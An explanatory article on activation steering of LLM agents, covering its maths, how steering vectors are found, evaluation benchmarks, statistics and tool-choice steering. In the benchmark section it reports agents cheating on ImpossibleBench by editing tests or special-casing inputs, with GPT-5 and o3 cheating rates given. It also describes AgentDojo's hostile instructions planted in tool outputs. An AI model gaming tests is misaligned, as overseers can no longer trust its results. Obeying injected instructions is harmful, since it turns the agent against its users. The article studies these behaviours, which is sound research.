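# Steering the Internal Representations of LLM Agents and Its Effect on Multi-Step Behaviour

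## What does it mean to steer an LLM agent through its internal representations?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop, where it repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result as it works towards a goal. To turn input text into an action, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering means changing these numbers while the model runs in order to change what it does. The model's weights, which are the parameters set during training, stay the same. The change is usually along a single direction in the space of activations, which researchers label with a meaning such as "calls a tool" or "acts without asking".

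Much of the early work on language models concerned single replies. In an agent, the same small change to internal representations affects a whole trajectory, which is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one run.

### One household task

*ALFWorld* (2020), by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, presents a text game of household chores that makes the loop easy to see. Researchers still use the game. *Multi$^2$* (2026), a study of hierarchical teams of LLM agents, gives the example of cleaning a spatula and putting it on the dining table.

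In one of the game's sample runs, the task is to put a clean cloth in the bathtub basin. The player walks to a drawer, opens it, finds only a candle and closes it. The player then walks to the countertop, takes one of the two cloths there, carries it to the sink, cleans it, walks to the bathtub and puts it down, and the game displays a win. The run takes nine commands, and the game returns a line or two of text after each. An agent that put the cloth in the bathtub without cleaning it would fail, because the usual score counts only runs that complete the whole instruction.

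Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop a compact notation. At step $t$ the agent has a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

which lists every observation $o$ and action $a$ so far, and it picks its next action with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. The function $\pi$ is the agent's policy. Yao and colleagues also let the model produce "thoughts", stretches of free text about what to do next. A thought moves nothing in the bathroom. It only lengthens the context from which the model computes later actions.

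In most current agents, an action is a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that the surrounding program recognises and carries out. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal assistant built on this pattern, in which the tool's return value goes back into the context and informs the next round of reasoning. Mistakes enter the context in the same way. In one run shown by Yao and colleagues, an agent that wrote no thoughts failed to register that a sink held no pepper shaker and kept issuing commands that could not work.

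### Where the model computes an action

The model produces an action such as "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1" token by token, using the same mechanism it uses for any other text. For each token, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This vector has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used for several of the tests in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023).

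The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write out the standard layer. With $h_l$ for the residual stream entering layer $l$, it reads

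$$h_{\text{mid}} = h_l + \text{Attn}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_{\text{mid}})),$$

where Norm rescales the vector. The plus signs are what make steering easy. Both steps read from the stream and write back by adding to it, as an introduction on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the insides of these models, explains. A vector that a researcher adds halfway up therefore reaches the later layers in the same way as anything the model put there itself. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into probabilities for the next one. Whether the agent's next command begins with "clean" or "put" thus depends on the residual stream at the token just before that word, with everything that attention has brought there from the rest of the transcript.

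A language model runs in two phases. In prefill, it processes the input text, many tokens in parallel. In decoding, it generates new tokens one by one, and each becomes input for the next. At every layer, attention computes two vectors per token, a key and a value, which determine how much later tokens draw on that token and what they draw from it. Recomputing these vectors for the whole text at each step would be wasteful, so the software stores them in a key-value cache.

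An agent alternates between prefill and decoding. The room description goes through prefill, the model decodes "go to countertop 1", the game's reply goes through prefill, and so on. Through the cache, an intervention can affect later tokens even after it ends. Suppose a researcher steers at layer 13 while the model decodes one command, then switches the steering off. The keys and values that the layers above computed for those tokens still carry the change, and later tokens attend to them. If the agent's software discards the cache and reprocesses the transcript as plain text, the steering can affect later tokens only through the words of the command.

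### Adding a direction and removing one

Two operations cover most of what follows. Addition shifts an activation $h$ along a steering vector $v$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where the steering strength $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift and a negative $\alpha$ reverses it. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction $d$ of length one:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

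The dot product $h \cdot d$ (multiply matching entries, then sum) measures how far $h$ extends along $d$.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the unit vector $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ represents "calls a tool", and the agent's activation is $(2, 1)$ at a moment when it needs a tool and $(1, -2)$ at a moment when it does not. The dot products of these activations with $d$ are $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$ and $0.6 - 1.6 = -1$. Addition here uses $v = d$ and $\alpha = 3$.

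| Activation | Extent along $d$ | After addition | New extent | After ablation | New extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | (2.8, 0.4) | 2 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

Addition shifts both activations by the same amount along $d$, so the gap of 3 between them remains. The agent becomes more inclined to use tools in every situation, but the two situations can still be distinguished in later layers. Ablation sets both activations to zero along $d$, which makes the situations indistinguishable in that direction. Subtraction can't replace ablation, because subtracting $2d$ brings the first activation to zero but the second to −3. Neither addition nor ablation changes the activations in directions orthogonal to $d$.

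A variant sets the extent an activation should have along $d$ after steering and calculates the push needed to reach it. Skifstad and colleagues choose a target extent $\beta^*$ and add $(\beta^* - h \cdot d)\,d$, which they prove is the smallest change that reaches the target. With a target of 5, the first activation in the table needs a push of 3 and the second a push of 6. With a target of 0, the formula is the same as ablation. Their full method also uses a linear approximation of each layer to predict how a push will affect later layers.

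Values of $\alpha$ from different studies are hard to compare, because the size of the shift also depends on the length of $v$, and typical activation lengths vary from layer to layer. Too large a shift in any direction damages the output. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) capped their multipliers because text quality, as judged by both human readers and GPT-4, fell at higher values.

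Steering methods also differ in which tokens they modify. Turner and colleagues add their vector near the start of the prompt, Panickssery and colleagues at every token after the prompt, and Skifstad and colleagues at the final token only, though in all layers. In chat, the tokens after the prompt are the model's reply. An agent's transcript also contains tool results, which come after the original prompt but which the model did not write, so anyone who applies the method of steering every token after the prompt to an agent has to decide whether to include them.

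### How researchers find the direction

The commonest method is the difference of means. It starts from contrastive pairs, inputs that differ in the behaviour of interest and as little as possible in anything else. For an agent, a pair might be two copies of one transcript, the first ending in a tool call and the second in a direct answer. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer and subtracts the averages:

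$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

If the activations before tool calls averaged $(4, 3)$ and those before direct answers averaged $(1, -1)$, then $v$ would be $(3, 4)$. Dividing $v$ by its length, 5, gives the $d$ in the table.

Each of Panickssery and colleagues' pairs consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by the letter "A" in one copy and "B" in the other, where one letter stands for a behaviour such as flattering the user. They take the activations at the letter itself. These always separate by letter, whatever the letter stands for, which could be mistaken for a difference in behaviour. The researchers therefore also looked for a separation by behaviour, and found it from about a third of the way up the model. For refusing requests, in the smaller of their two models, it was visible at layer 10 and absent at layer 9. Wehner, Abdelnabi and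 colleagues (2025) advise randomising the order of the answers to avoid confusing letter with behaviour, in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers. The same kind of mistake is possible with agent transcripts, because a tool call differs from a plain answer in its brackets and field names as well as in the decision behind it.

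A steering vector can also come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from an activation whether some property holds, such as whether a tool call comes next. The probe usually computes $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activation, and converts the result into a probability. The weights $w$ point in the direction along which that probability rises, so a researcher can use them as the steering vector. However, a probe learns whatever best separates the two classes, which may not be what drives the behaviour. Wehner and colleagues also report the criticism that a probe provides a direction but not how far to move along it.

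Both methods look for one concept that the researcher has picked beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reverses the order: it learns thousands of directions first, and people then try to say what each one means. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, give the usual equations,

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ to match $h$ while only a few entries of $f$, the features, are active at once. Each feature has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, and that column is a direction in the residual stream that one can add or ablate. Labels come from reading the texts on which a feature is most active, a job that researchers now often hand to another LLM. The drawbacks are that an SAE needs far more data than the other two methods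 and that nothing guarantees a feature for the concept one wants.

Wong and colleagues wanted features for particular languages, but most of the candidates responded to punctuation or spacing. To remove these, they fed the model sequences of random tokens and discarded every feature that was also consistently active on those. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, fewer than five features per language typically remained. Their steering vector is a weighted sum of the remaining features' columns, scaled to length one and multiplied by $\alpha$.

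### Early experiments

Researchers had earlier steered image generators in a similar way, for example by pushing them along a "smile" direction. The recent history of steering begins with a network that acted in steps but did not process language. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a small image-processing network of 3.5 million parameters that repeatedly takes a picture of a maze as input and picks one of five moves. In training, a piece of cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

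The "top-right vector" is the difference between the network's activations on a maze and on a copy in which the reachable top-right point is higher. Across 100 mazes, adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to do so. Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between activations with and without cheese in the maze, weakened the network's pursuit of cheese, but adding it had no effect.

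The *Activation Engineering* index on the forum LessWrong dates the top-right vector to 31 March 2023 and a post on steering GPT-2-XL to 13 May. The language-model version became Activation Addition, in which Turner and colleagues built a vector from a single pair of prompts. When they added the vector for "Love" minus "Hate", the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

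*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023) set out a broader programme that combined reading concepts such as honesty from activations with controlling them. In December, Panickssery and colleagues introduced Contrastive Activation Addition, which averaged over hundreds of pairs because a vector from one pair is noisy. It changed seven behaviours in the chat versions of Llama 2, including flattery and refusal. By then the research used question answering and no longer studied step-by-step behaviour, such as that of the maze network.

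### What makes an intervention interpretable

The maze vectors had sensible names, but each worked in only one direction, which is a good reason to distinguish a vector's name from its effect. An intervention is interpretable when researchers state what the vector represents and that claim can be tested separately from the vector's effect on behaviour. Some methods use gradient descent to adjust a vector until adding it makes the desired outputs likely. Such a vector may steer well even though researchers have not stated what it represents.

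Zou and colleagues sort the possible tests into four kinds, and a "calls a tool" direction shows what each would involve:

- Correlation: in transcripts that played no part in building the vector, $h \cdot d$ should be higher just before tool calls than elsewhere.
- Manipulation: adding the vector should raise the rate of tool calls, and subtracting it should lower the rate.
- Termination: if the model needs the direction in order to call tools, ablating it should make calls rarer.
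- Recovery: putting the removed component back should restore them.

Only the first of these checks the label without intervening on the model. The other three test causal effects, and a direction can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Zou and colleagues caution that a direction that detects a concept well may not control it.

Wong and colleagues tested their language features in both ways. For every language except English, the leading feature was strongly active on text in that language and close to zero on text in the other four languages compared. Ablating a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and barely affected the others. Steering with the features changed the language of translations when the prompt did not name one. The results for English were weaker, possibly because English is entangled with general concepts throughout the model.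 Its leading feature was barely active and ablation had almost no effect, so the tests gave little support for labelling it "English".

The language case is easy because anyone can check whether a text is in Portuguese. "Acts without asking" is harder to define, and labels for such dispositions can be misleading even when the steering works.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and access

Prompt-based control changes the context $c_t$ by adding instructions, examples or retrieved guidance. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes the policy $\pi$ in every later run. Steering also changes $\pi$, but only while it is switched on, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. An operator could in principle steer an agent while it chooses a tool and switch steering off while it writes up the result.

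Steering overlaps with fine-tuning. Wehner and colleagues point out that adding a fixed vector to the output of an MLP layer is the same as changing that layer's bias, which is part of the model's weights. Steering still differs in that the vector can be switched on and off, and computing it as a difference of means involves no training. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector for a 7-billion-parameter model in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model took ten minutes on two. At that scale, the saving is too small to be a decisive reason to choose steering.

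The original argument for steering over prompting was that steering might elicit behaviour that no prompt could. Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. There might be no prompt that gets it to write eloquent mathematics, because such text would be improbable given what it had learned, but steering might activate both abilities at once. This was a conjecture, and comparing the two methods' performance requires experiments. A clearer difference is that an instruction appears in the transcript, where anyone reviewing the run can see it, while a steering vector does not. The vector's effects do appear there, because the steered agent's commands and their results become part of the context for every later step. After the first altered action, an intervention on $\pi$ has therefore changed $c_t$ too.

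Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which most users of AI systems lack. Panickssery and colleagues could work on Llama 2 because its weights were downloadable, and they modified the model's code to save activations and insert vectors. The developer of a closed model can do the same in-house, but customers can change only the prompt unless the provider builds in a control for steering. Researchers outside the companies that train the leading closed models therefore study steering in agents that run on open-weight models.

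## How can one tell that steering changed an agent's behaviour over many steps?

Researchers can measure the effect of steering on an agent at four levels: its next action, the pattern of its actions over a run, the length and order of the trajectory, and whether it completes the task. A change at one level often doesn't produce a change at the next, so a study that measures only tool calls can't show whether the agent got more done.

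### From the next action to the finished task

An agent's next action is the easiest behaviour to measure. In many models, every tool call opens with the same special token, so the probability of that token at the start of a reply measures the model's tendency to call a tool. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) computes this probability in a single pass, without generating any text, and uses it to choose which layer to steer. It measures actual call rates from full replies, because the model sometimes writes ordinary text before calling a tool.

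Steering can change an action's probability substantially without changing what the agent does. Suppose it raises the probability of a tool call from 2% to 30%, and the remaining 70% goes to a direct answer. An agent that always takes the most probable option still answers directly.

Researchers measure the pattern of actions by counting tool calls of each kind, repeated commands, invalid moves and questions to the user over a whole run. For example, *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines a command as redundant when the agent issues it twice in a row, and as invalid when the environment returns an error. Counts are easy to collect, but they don't show whether the extra actions helped. Chen and colleagues measured both searches and correct answers, and found that some steering strengths increased the number of searches without improving accuracy.

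The length of a trajectory is the number of commands the agent executes before it succeeds or runs out of turns. A shorter trajectory is better only among successful runs, since an agent that gives up early also has a short one. For this reason, *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026), a study of agents that use a classical planning program, omits the step counts of versions that hit dead ends. The order of commands also matters. In the bathtub task described earlier, an agent that issues the winning commands but cleans the cloth last fails, although it takes each action as many times as in a successful run.

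Users care about task success, but it doesn't show how the agent got there. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, point out that a run that succeeds after ten steps may include six poor ones. They also describe a failed run that began well. The agent had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet, and it searched the nearby shelves before trying to use a drawer that did not exist. To find the step where a run goes wrong, they let the agent continue from each point several times and average the final scores. If the average is 0.7 before an action and 0.2 after it, the run went wrong at that action. The method takes a lot of compute, because estimating the value of one step requires many complete runs.

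### How small changes add up

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability $p^{20}$:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36, \qquad 0.97^{20} \approx 0.54.$$

A two-point improvement in per-step success raises task success by 18 points, yet a test of single actions could easily miss it. Small harms also compound. If per-step success falls to 93%, the agent completes only 23% of tasks.

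A vector can improve the behaviour it targets and still make the agent worse, because small losses at other steps compound. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, each independently of the others. If the agent gets one step, a tool choice, right 80% of the time and each of the other 19 right 98% of the time, it completes $0.80 \times 0.98^{19} \approx 54\%$ of tasks. A vector that makes the tool choice perfect but lowers the other steps to 96% reduces completion to $0.96^{19} \approx 46\%$. A study that measured only tool choice would find the improvement from 80% to 100% and miss the drop in completed tasks.

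Real agents can often recover from a mistake, which weakens the effect. If the agent may retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, then 95% per attempt becomes 99.75% per step and the agent completes 95% of tasks. At 97% per attempt it completes 98%, so the same two-point improvement now raises task success by only 3 points. The opposite happens with agents that get stuck in loops, because one error causes several more. How much a change in single actions affects task success therefore depends on how easily the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes.

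### What the test environments score

ALFWorld, a household game, has six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Shridhar and colleagues provide 140 test tasks in rooms that appear in the training data and 134 in new rooms. When a command fails, the game prints "Nothing happens", so invalid moves are easy to count. Besides the usual all-or-nothing score, there is a partial score for the share of a task's conditions that the agent meets. "Put a hot potato on the countertop" has three conditions, and an agent that puts a cold potato there meets one of them. In the new rooms of the visual version of the game, Shridhar and colleagues' own agent completed 10% of tasks and met 20% of the conditions.

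The turn limit also affects the success rate. Zhao and colleagues stop an ALFWorld run after 50 turns, while Song and Hoehndorf stop it after 150. A slow agent may fail under the shorter limit but pass under the longer one, so success rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. Each instruction in *WebShop* (2022) specifies attributes, options such as a colour, and a maximum price, and the agent has to find and buy a matching product. *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions* (2024) writes out the reward:

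$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{|U_{\text{att}} \cap Y_{\text{att}}| + |U_{\text{opt}} \cap Y_{\text{opt}}| + 1[y_{\text{price}} \le u_{\text{price}}]}{|U_{\text{att}}| + |U_{\text{opt}}| + 1}.$$

Here $U$ and $u$ stand for what the user asked for, and $Y$ and $y$ for what the agent bought. The last term in the numerator is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward if the agent bought the wrong kind of product. If the user wants a blue, machine-washable cotton rug under $40 and the agent buys a blue, machine-washable wool rug for $35, the purchase matches one of the two attributes (machine-washable but not cotton), the one option (blue) and the price limit, so $r = 3/4$.

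*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) explains that studies summarise these rewards as an average score, which is the average reward times 100, and a success rate, which is the share of purchases with a reward of exactly 1. These measures can rank agents differently. An agent that always buys the wool rug has an average score of 75 and a success rate of zero, while an agent that buys the perfect product half the time and a product with a reward of 0 otherwise has an average score of 50 and a success rate of 50%.

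ScienceWorld simulates an elementary-school science laboratory. In a melting task, the agent must select the substance and turn it from solid to liquid. *ScienceWorld* (2022) adds between 2 and 15 optional subgoals per task, such as turning on the stove, and scales the total score to between 0 and 1. The optional subgoals reward the usual route, so a partial score depends somewhat on how closely the agent followed it. An agent that misses an early required goal can also get a very low score even if it otherwise behaves sensibly. *AgentBoard* (2024) therefore relabels the subgoals so that partial scores track progress more evenly, and also adds subgoals to ALFWorld.

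Partial credit can hide serious errors unless the scoring rules account for them. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates apps through their screens, gives equal credit for each subgoal but adds a veto. In one task, spending the user's coins on a video without permission triggers the veto.

BabyAI is a simple grid world in which the agent sees only part of the map and follows instructions to move and handle objects. Zhao and colleagues report the agent's average reward.

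AgentDojo and ImpossibleBench test how an agent behaves as well as how capable it is. AgentDojo gives an agent tools such as email and banking, and puts hostile instructions in the data that the tools return. It measures how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, and how often the agent does what the attacker wants.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives an agent programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 where the specification implies 2. The agent has instructions to follow the specification, so any pass means that it cheated, for instance by editing the test or writing code that recognises the test's input. On bugs from real software projects with one altered test value, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks.

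On both of these benchmarks, an agent that does nothing gets a perfect safety score, because it never obeys an attacker or passes an impossible test. A vector that breaks the agent would therefore look like successful alignment, so the safety score has to appear next to a score for ordinary tasks. Zhong and colleagues report cheating rates together with results on the unaltered benchmarks.

ALFWorld has a different problem, which is that strong models already complete nearly all of its tasks. In Song and Hoehndorf's tests, GPT-5.1, a frontier model that newer ones have since overtaken, completed 98.5% of the 134 tasks in a plain loop of thoughts and actions, using about 11 commands on average. The unsteered 4-billion-parameter model in Zhao and colleagues' tests completed about 31%. If steering helps such a model, it may be correcting mistakes that a strong agent no longer makes, so the gain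 is weak evidence about strong agents. GPT-5.1's success rate could rise by at most 1.5 percentage points, so for strong agents the number of steps is more informative than the success rate. Robotouille, a simulated kitchen, is harder. The same GPT-5.1 agent succeeded 24.7% of the time on the part where actions take effect only after a delay.

### Ruling out other explanations

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its output, so the basic control is to repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and on the same tokens. If a random vector makes an agent ask fewer questions just as reliably as the "acts without asking" vector, the effect can't be attributed to what that vector is supposed to represent. A single random vector may be unusual by chance, so it is better to test several. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto,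 2026) uses at least five for each combination of model and behaviour.

Testing a range of strengths guards against pushes that are too weak as well as too strong. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), which studies single answers rather than agents, reports an example of a push that was too weak. A strength that worked on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model changed 13 of 1,624 answers when applied to a Gemma model, while a random vector changed 12. The natural differences between Gemma's activations were about 37 times as large, so the push was comparatively tiny, and the similar counts don't show that the direction is irrelevant in Gemma. A strength scaled to Gemma's own activations changed 118 answers. The paper recommends reporting the number of changed answers next to every effect, and reporting the number of changed actions would suit agent studies.

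Steering too strongly degrades the output. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models as they wrote summaries, using strengths from −5 to 5. Beyond about 2 in either direction, models began to invent facts that suited the steering, and at still higher strengths they repeated the same words. For agents, the invented facts are more worrying than the repetition, because a fluent false claim passes a check for garbled output and stays in the context for every later step. Pinto requires testing at least five strengths, partly because the same direction can look stronger in an agent than in chat at one strength and weaker at another.

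Broken output can even produce the best result in a study. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested an autonomy vector in 50 scenarios and counted how often the agent asked the user for help. At a strength of 5 the agent never asked, so it scored slightly better than at a strength of 3, but it also made no tool calls in any scenario. Yap could see this only because the study also recorded the share of runs without tool calls. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, in which heavily steered models called tools that did not exist.

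Excluding broken runs can bias the results, because the remaining runs are probably the easier cases. Pinto had 200 test items per condition and dropped runs that were incoherent or that the scorer could not classify. In one of the comparisons that stayed in the main analysis, this left only 8 usable pairs at the worst steering strength. For task success, it is safer to count broken runs as failures and report how many there were. To detect a loss of general ability that the target task doesn't reveal, the researcher also runs the steered agent on tasks for which the steered behaviour is irrelevant, where its scores should stay the same.

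Steering should also be compared with a well-written prompt. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on a set of programming problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. None of the prompts made a statistically significant difference to performance on the original problems. A vector that halved cheating under the loose prompt would seem effective, but adding a few sentences to the prompt would reduce cheating far more. Prompting is not always this effective, since OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt. A researcher who tries dozens of layers and strengths should put similar effort into wording the prompt, and should choose the best steering setup and the best prompt on tasks that are not part of the final test.

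Finally, the steered and unsteered agents should face the same tasks from the same starting states, with the same random seeds. Matching the seeds helps less after the first changed action, because the contexts then differ and the same random numbers select different words. Several seeds per task are better than one, and Chen and colleagues use three. Yap and Pinto remove another source of noise by giving the agents fixed tool responses, but a stored response can't show whether an unexpected action would have worked.

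### How much 134 tasks can show

Zhao and colleagues' unsteered 4-billion-parameter model completed 30.60% of ALFWorld tasks and the steered one 40.30%. For the 134 tasks in new rooms, these percentages correspond to 41 and 54 successes, a gain of 13 tasks or 9.7 points. If the two results came from separate sets of 134 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.306 \times 0.694}{134} + \frac{0.403 \times 0.597}{134}} \approx 0.058.$$

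The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 11.4 points, to either side of the gain, from about −1.7 to +21.1 points. The result is therefore compatible with a slight harm and with a gain twice as large as the observed one. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of the observed size would require roughly 380 tasks per condition, and ALFWorld has only 274 test tasks in total.

Pairing can narrow the interval a good deal without any new tasks. When both agents attempt the same tasks, those that both complete or both fail tell nothing about which agent is better. Only the tasks with different outcomes matter. Let $b$ be the number that only the steered agent completes and $c$ the number that only the unsteered agent completes. With $n$ tasks, the standard error becomes

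$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The totals of 41 and 54 fix the difference, $b - c = 13$, but not the two numbers themselves. Several possibilities fit:

| Only the steered agent succeeds ($b$) | Only the unsteered agent succeeds ($c$) | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | +4.7 to +14.7 |
| 20 | 7 | +2.3 to +17.1 |
| 30 | 17 | −0.2 to +19.6 |
| 37 | 24 | −1.6 to +21.0 |

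In the top row, steering turned 13 failed runs into successes and caused no new failures, which would be good evidence that it helps. In the bottom row, it changed the outcome of 61 tasks, almost as many as if the two agents' results were unrelated, so pairing hardly improves the comparison. The first intervention reliably improves the agent, while the second changes which tasks it can do. Readers can tell these apart if a study publishes $b$ and $c$, but not from the two success rates alone.

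Smaller effects are even harder to detect. Kaur and colleagues report a 1.1% gain in ScienceWorld from steering at a single step. In a test of a few hundred tasks, one can distinguish a difference of that size from chance only if nearly all the other tasks end the same way with and without steering.

Testing more settings also makes false positives more likely. Yap compared 35 steered conditions with one baseline. Even if steering had no effect, one or two conditions would pass the usual 5% threshold on average. Yap therefore divided the threshold by 35, to about 0.14%. With 50 scenarios per condition, only large effects are likely to pass such a strict test, so a vector that fails it may still have a moderate effect.

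## Can steering control whether an agent calls a tool, and which one?

Adding one vector to an agent's activations can change whether it calls a tool and which tool it calls. Most of the evidence comes from single decisions, and the few tests on longer runs give mixed results.

### Switching from one tool to another

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the choice of tool separately from the decision to call one. Its main prompts contain a list of 15 invented tools, such as `get_weather`, `send_email` and `book_flight`, followed by a user's request and the opening of a tool call. The model therefore has to call a tool, and it writes the tool's name next.

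For each tool, they ran the model on two or three requests that should lead to it and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt. They call this average the tool vector. To turn a call to tool $a$ into a call to tool $b$, they add the scaled difference between the two tool vectors:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a).$$

In the main experiment, they do this once, at the last prompt token in the last layer, with $\alpha = 0.7$. The model then writes the rest of the call without further steering.

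The researchers tested all 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools on a request not used to build the vectors, using eight Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. With steering, the tool call named the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% without steering. In the three models they examined in depth, random vectors of the same length switched at most 3 of the 210 pairs.

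Most of these switches make the call worse, for example by booking a flight when the user asked about the weather, so the switching rate measures control rather than benefit. A test on MetaTool, a benchmark with ten similar tools per request, comes closer to measuring benefit. When the three models had picked the wrong tool, steering them towards the right one, which the researchers supplied, succeeded in 44% to 50% of cases. Steering the same requests towards a random third tool, which was also wrong, succeeded more often, in 57% to 63%. The researchers also tried steering without the right answer, by pushing the least certain 30% of calls towards the next-best tool according to the model's activations. This made no real difference in one model and lowered the number of correct calls in the other two, in the worst case from 713 to 660 out of 995.

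### Why `get_weather` cannot become `get_news`

Four of the 15 tool names (`get_weather`, `get_news`, `get_stock_price` and `get_directions`) begin with the same token, "get". In the eight main models, steering at the last layer never changed a call to one of these four tools into a call to another of the four.

Suppose a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and a researcher steers towards `get_news` by adding a vector at the model's last layer. The vector can change the first token of the tool name, but `get_news` and `get_weather` both start with "get", so that token stays the same. The model generates later tokens using the prompt's cached keys and values, which the vector doesn't affect because no higher layer computes keys and values from the steered activation. The model therefore completes the name as `get_weather`.

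For the same reason, steering can redirect a request for any of the other 11 tools to only one of the four "get" tools, the one the model is most likely to choose after writing "get". This limit rules out the 12 pairs within the group and $11 \times 3 = 33$ pairs that lead into it, which leaves $210 - 12 - 33 = 165$ pairs. The three best models switched 161 to 163 pairs, so the limit explains nearly all of their failures.

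Giving every tool a name with a different first token raised the number of switched pairs in Qwen 3 4B from 150 to 188. Writing the shared beginning of the names into the prompt and steering at its last token also worked, switching at least 31 of 36 trials among the four "get" tools in each of the three models. Steering at a middle layer was less effective, even though the layers above it write to the cache. At the usual strength, it almost never separated the four tools. At $\alpha = 2$, it did so in 24 of 36 trials in Gemma 3 4B but in at most 2 in the other two models.

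Real tool lists have the same problem. In the sample from ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces, three tools from each domain share a first word. In the eight main models, steering produced the first word of the target's domain in 87% to 100% of trials but the exact tool in only 23% to 37%. Scoring only the first word would therefore greatly overstate control over which tool is called. Longer lists make this worse. With 150 tools, the three models named the exact target in 20% to 25% of pairs, and most failures began with the right word but went on to name another tool.

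### Is the vector more than a boost to a word?

At the last layer, having the software write the first token of the target tool's name works better than steering and is much simpler. With this method, Qwen 3 4B names the target in 165 of 210 pairs, compared with 148 under steering, and the other two models show the same pattern. There is little reason to compute tool vectors if they only raise the score of a word.

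Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing two directions of equal length at different layers, using the list in which every tool name starts with a different token. The "tool direction" is the difference between tool vectors. The "word direction" is the one that most directly raises the score of the target tool's first token over that of the original tool's. At the last layer of Qwen 3 4B, the word direction switched all 210 pairs and the tool direction switched 188. At layer 24 of 36, the tool direction switched 123 pairs and the word direction switched 69. The tool direction also switched more pairs in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B (108 versus 37) and Llama 3.1 8B (63 versus 9).

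They also removed the part of the tool direction that overlapped with the word direction. Most of the switches still occurred at those middle layers, but almost none did at the last layer. The middle-layer vector therefore affects the choice of tool before the model turns that choice into a name. The researchers picked the layers where the gap was largest, which exaggerates it somewhat, but the tool direction still had the larger effect at the same layers on other requests.

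### Do the arguments still fit?

A tool call also needs arguments, such as the city for a weather report. On the 15-tool list, after successful switches at the last layer, the argument names were valid for the new tool in 82% to 96% of calls, depending on the model. A call with valid argument names may still be useless. For example, Gemma 3 4B looked up Apple's shares when the researchers steered a request for a 7am alarm towards the stock-price tool. It made a sensible call when they steered a request about the weather in Tokyo towards the search tool, searching for "weather in Tokyo".

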